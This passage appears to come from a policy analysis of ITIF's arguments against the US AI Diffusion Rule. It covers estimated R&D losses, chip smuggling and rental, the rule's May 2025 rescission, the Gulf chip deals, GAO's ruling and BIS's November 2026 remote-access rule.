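Individual companies can suffer much more. ITIF's best example is Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing machines. When US rules stopped it from supplying Huawei, its Japanese rival Advantest took over that business. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 58 percent in 2024. Its R&D spending grew by roughly half, while Teradyne's fell after adjusting for inflation. ITIF did not estimate how much of Teradyne's decline came from losing Huawei rather than from other customers, but the case shows how quickly a company with a strong foreign competitor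 can fall behind.

In the other report, Long estimated that a complete break with China would reduce R&D by $14 billion, or 24 percent. This follows almost directly from her assumption that American chip companies would keep spending 17.7 percent of revenue on R&D, as they did in 2024, so each dollar of lost sales removed 17.7 cents of research. She considered this conservative because companies usually cut the share as well when revenue falls. Schumacher thought the largest chip companies had enough market share and profit to protect their research budgets.

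Long's results also conflict with Castro's claim that dollars spent on Chinese chips would move from American research to China. Of the $77 billion in lost sales, she expected Chinese companies to gain only $9 billion and companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan to gain $62 billion. She divided the sales according to each country's existing share of the market, including memory and sensors as well as AI chips. She also assumed that Washington would not restrict foreign-made chips that use American technology. The Diffusion Rule did restrict those chips, so its caps would have limited many allied suppliers too. American companies might then have lost fewer sales, with a larger share of them going to China.

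Neither report estimates losses in the middle tier. *Backfire* concerns sales to Huawei, and Long's model concerns sales to China. Harithas put the cost of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion. At that price, if the caps had prevented the sale of 200,000 a year, a number chosen only for illustration, American companies would have lost roughly $5 billion in sales. Long's ratio would then imply a cut in research of about $890 million, or 1.6 percent of the industry's total. Some of the sales would have moved elsewhere, since Harithas expected data-center projects to shift from countries like Malaysia to uncapped ones, especially Australia, where American companies could still supply the chips.

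### Would narrower controls stop diversion?

Harithas explained that BIS chose country caps over the more targeted controls ITIF preferred because officials could not inspect every data center and reseller. They tried instead to reduce the number of spare chips that might reach China.

Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* suggested that smugglers had probably brought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips into China, compared with the roughly one million chips, mostly weaker models, that Nvidia delivered legally in 2024. In September 2026, The Straits Times described the flow of Nvidia's most advanced chips as modest.

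Even if smugglers gathered 50,000 chips in one building, the cluster would be half the size of the smallest one ITIF wanted to watch. But a cluster that small can still do important work. According to Harithas, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips that were older and slower than the H100.

The caps would not have stopped the smuggling either. A single country's cap was comparable to the whole estimated flow of smuggled chips, and thirty front companies using the small-order exception could have collected another 51,000 H100s in a year. The rule's main advantage was that exporters had to notify BIS of these orders and validated data centers had to report what they held. Investigators could use these records to look for missing chips, which is hard to do if nobody recorded the original sale.

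Renting may involve many more chips than smuggling. Harithas cited a projection that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, would lease 628 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that capacity could run about 450,000 H100s if ByteDance used all of it for AI. Outsiders have trouble finding out who uses a particular set of chips. For example, Tanner reported in *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access* that Malaysia's YTL denied a media report that its data centers had helped Chinese customers get access to Nvidia chips.

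ITIF's plan would work better here, since 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts and a site that size is hard to hide. But satellite images can't show who is renting it. The government would still need operators to check their customers and report large training runs, as the Diffusion Rule required of companies with universal authorizations. ITIF could have added this requirement for big sites without supporting country caps. A Chinese company could respond by spreading its work over several smaller data centers, although that would make it harder to train a single large model.

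Smuggled parts may matter as much as smuggled GPUs. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which it had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei could make 430,000 chips with memory it stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 with other smuggled memory. Neither the country caps nor ITIF's limit on large clusters would have stopped those parts from reaching Huawei.

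## The rescission and ITIF's position since

BIS dropped the country caps before any country could reach one, so ITIF's prediction was never directly tested. On 7 May 2025, eight days before the compliance deadline, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration would scrap the rule. According to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*, a BIS spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule". Officials had not decided whether to replace it with a new rule or an executive order. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which Trump was about to visit, were lobbying hard for looser restrictions.

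The official announcement followed on 13 May in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and to issue a replacement, but gave no date for either.

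BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation with burdensome requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". ITIF had made similar complaints in January. But BIS did not mention ITIF's main prediction, that capped countries would turn to Chinese chips. There is no evidence that ITIF influenced the decision. Nvidia, Oracle and the Gulf governments had also objected and had much more at stake.

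ITIF does not seem to have commented on the rescission. None of the ten press releases it issued between 6 and 27 May concerned the Diffusion Rule, and the statement its Center for Data Innovation issued on the day of the announcement was about state AI laws. ITIF's article of 5 May came out two days before news of the plan to rescind the rule. ITIF's news clips mention a submission to BIS about tariffs on imported semiconductors, but it is unclear whether ITIF also filed a comment on the Diffusion Rule before the comment period closed on 15 May.

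### The warning about Huawei's chips

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. Two dealt with the diversion of American chips and their use in training Chinese AI models. The third concerned Huawei, the competitor that ITIF worried about most.

BIS initially stated that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, as Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported. The press release on the BIS website now refers only to guidance "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that BIS published an updated release on 16 May.

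Even with the softer wording, buyers had reason to worry. According to Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, BIS based the guidance on its view that the chips "were likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls". General Prohibition 10 bars people from buying or using a product they know was made or shipped in violation of the export rules. A data-center operator in Malaysia could risk US penalties for using Ascend chips even if it had no American suppliers. BIS was lifting the limits on American chips while discouraging countries from buying the Chinese chips that ITIF expected them to turn to.

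### The Gulf deals

Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement. Nvidia agreed to sell Humain, the kingdom's new state-backed AI company, an initial 18,000 GB300 chips, with several hundred thousand more to follow over five years. Two days later the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. News reports described a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest. In return, the UAE promised to fund data centers in the United States at least as large as its own and to strengthen its safeguards against diversion.

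Both countries still needed export licenses, which took about six months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

The 35,000 chips come to about 1.9 billion TPP, the equivalent of 119,000 H100s, if each GB300 counts as one processor with the speed Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's B300. That is more than twice a country's three-year cap under the Diffusion Rule. But as validated end users, G42 and Humain could each have held up to 5.064 billion TPP by 2027, so the rule might have allowed the same purchases. The larger plan for the UAE would have been harder to fit within that limit. If G42's 100,000 chips a year were all GB300s, G42 would have exceeded the 2027 limit with its first year's supply.

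The deals show that two middle-tier governments wanted American chips when they could get them in very large numbers. They are weak evidence for or against ITIF's prediction, which was about countries that could not get enough. The Huawei guidance makes the deals even harder to interpret, because a Gulf company that preferred Ascend chips would have had to consider the legal risk. Most middle-tier countries also have far less money and influence in Washington than Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

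G42's earlier break with Huawei is slightly better evidence, since the company could choose between suppliers. But it gained access to Nvidia chips in return, and a country that had used up its cap might have had less to gain by avoiding Chinese suppliers.

### A rule that stayed on the books

The Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS formally removed it in November 2026. Before then, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the Congressional Review Act applied to the May 2025 press release BIS had used to set the rule aside. The Act requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect and allows Congress to vote to reject it.

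The Commerce Department argued that it did not have to send the release to Congress, because the release only began the process of rescinding the rule and told the public how BIS would use its enforcement discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision dated 12 May 2026, GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final. But it found that the order not to enforce the rule was final and was itself a rule, since it suspended licensing and reporting requirements for every company at once. GAO also noted that Commerce had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". BIS should therefore have sent the order to Congress first.

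The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. It was unclear which parts of the rule still mattered, since some had restated older BIS guidance.

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies needed a license to sell advanced chips to any firm with a Chinese parent, even if the firm itself was outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described an 18-month enforcement gap in which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap.

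The administration had also tried to write a replacement. In late February 2026 it sent a draft global chip-licensing rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. The draft would have required some foreign buyers to invest in the United States, and the Commerce Department said it was not a return to the Diffusion Rule. According to Tom's Hardware, the draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March without explanation, and a US official told Reuters it had never gone beyond an early stage. ITIF does not appear to have commented on this plan either.

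### What ITIF has argued since

ITIF did respond when the administration relaxed its restrictions on China itself. The April 2025 ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China had led the company to take a $5.5 billion write-off, according to Brookings. The Commerce Department reversed the ban in July. In *Allowing Nvidia's H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership*, Castro (2025) called the reversal "a welcome course correction". He repeated ITIF's warning about losing sales to Huawei and added that overly rigid controls push Chinese developers toward technology outside American influence.

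This time a member of the administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, gave nearly the same reason as ITIF. He wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

By June 2026 Castro was arguing that the controls on China were making it a stronger competitor. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) responded to a report of hundreds of cases in which Chinese military entities had sought Nvidia chips. Castro thought policymakers should judge the controls by whether they preserved America's technological lead. Five years earlier, Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and Chinese developers built their software around CUDA. By 2026, Huawei was expanding with little foreign competition, and Chinese companies were designing products for Chinese hardware. Castro accepted that the controls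 had delayed projects and forced China to use weaker chips, but he did not consider delay a strategic success.

Attempts by the Chinese military to buy Nvidia chips matter a great deal under the narrower aim that ITIF set for export controls in January 2025. Castro's broader test is harder to apply because it requires an estimate of how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls, and he didn't offer one. He wrote that much of China's computing power was unused. That is hard to reconcile with the shortages that helped Huawei raise its prices, unless the idle chips were unsuitable for the work developers wanted to do.

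He also observed that Chinese agencies and industry associations often opposed returning to American suppliers even after Washington eased its restrictions. In January 2026, for example, Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged purchases of the H200, an Nvidia chip more powerful than the H20. The controls may have strengthened Beijing's resolve, as ITIF had warned. If they did, lifting them may not bring Chinese customers back.

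Castro (2026) returned to the subject in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* on 12 November 2026, after Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. Huang was under scrutiny for his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspected of helping Chinese customers get around the chip restrictions. Megaspeed, which denied wrongdoing, had reportedly bought about $4.8 billion in Nvidia hardware. Castro worried that Congress would respond with sweeping new limits, and he preferred targeted enforcement.

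Castro discussed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use through cloud services. He called the concern behind the bill legitimate but warned that an overly broad law could burden American cloud companies and create uncertainty for their lawful customers. He also criticized the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a chance to block certain chip sales to countries of concern, because he thought it would expose even sales that met existing requirements to political uncertainty.

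### The rule of November 2026

Four days after Castro's article appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its own rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS removed most of the old rule, including the controls on model weights. It kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide authority over foreign-made advanced chips that depend on US technology.

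The new rule addresses the rental problem directly. An exporter anywhere needs a license if it knows that a data center will use its chips to provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies that are based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau or have parent companies there. A data center that later starts renting that much computing power to such customers needs a license at that point, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to run TikTok's recommendations, but its suppliers would probably need licenses to let it train large AI models on those chips.

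BIS has moved closer to what ITIF wanted in January 2025 by restricting a particular group of users. But the threshold is far below the 100,000-GPU clusters that ITIF proposed to control, and operators have to find out who owns their customers.

BIS also began requiring licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a high risk of diversion. It exempted buyers with headquarters or parent companies in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports. BIS will judge other applications case by case, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore, which ITIF used as an example in January 2025, now has no cap, but Singaporean companies have no published allowance to plan around. ITIF's complaint about unpredictable licensing may therefore apply to them more than it would have under the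 Diffusion Rule.
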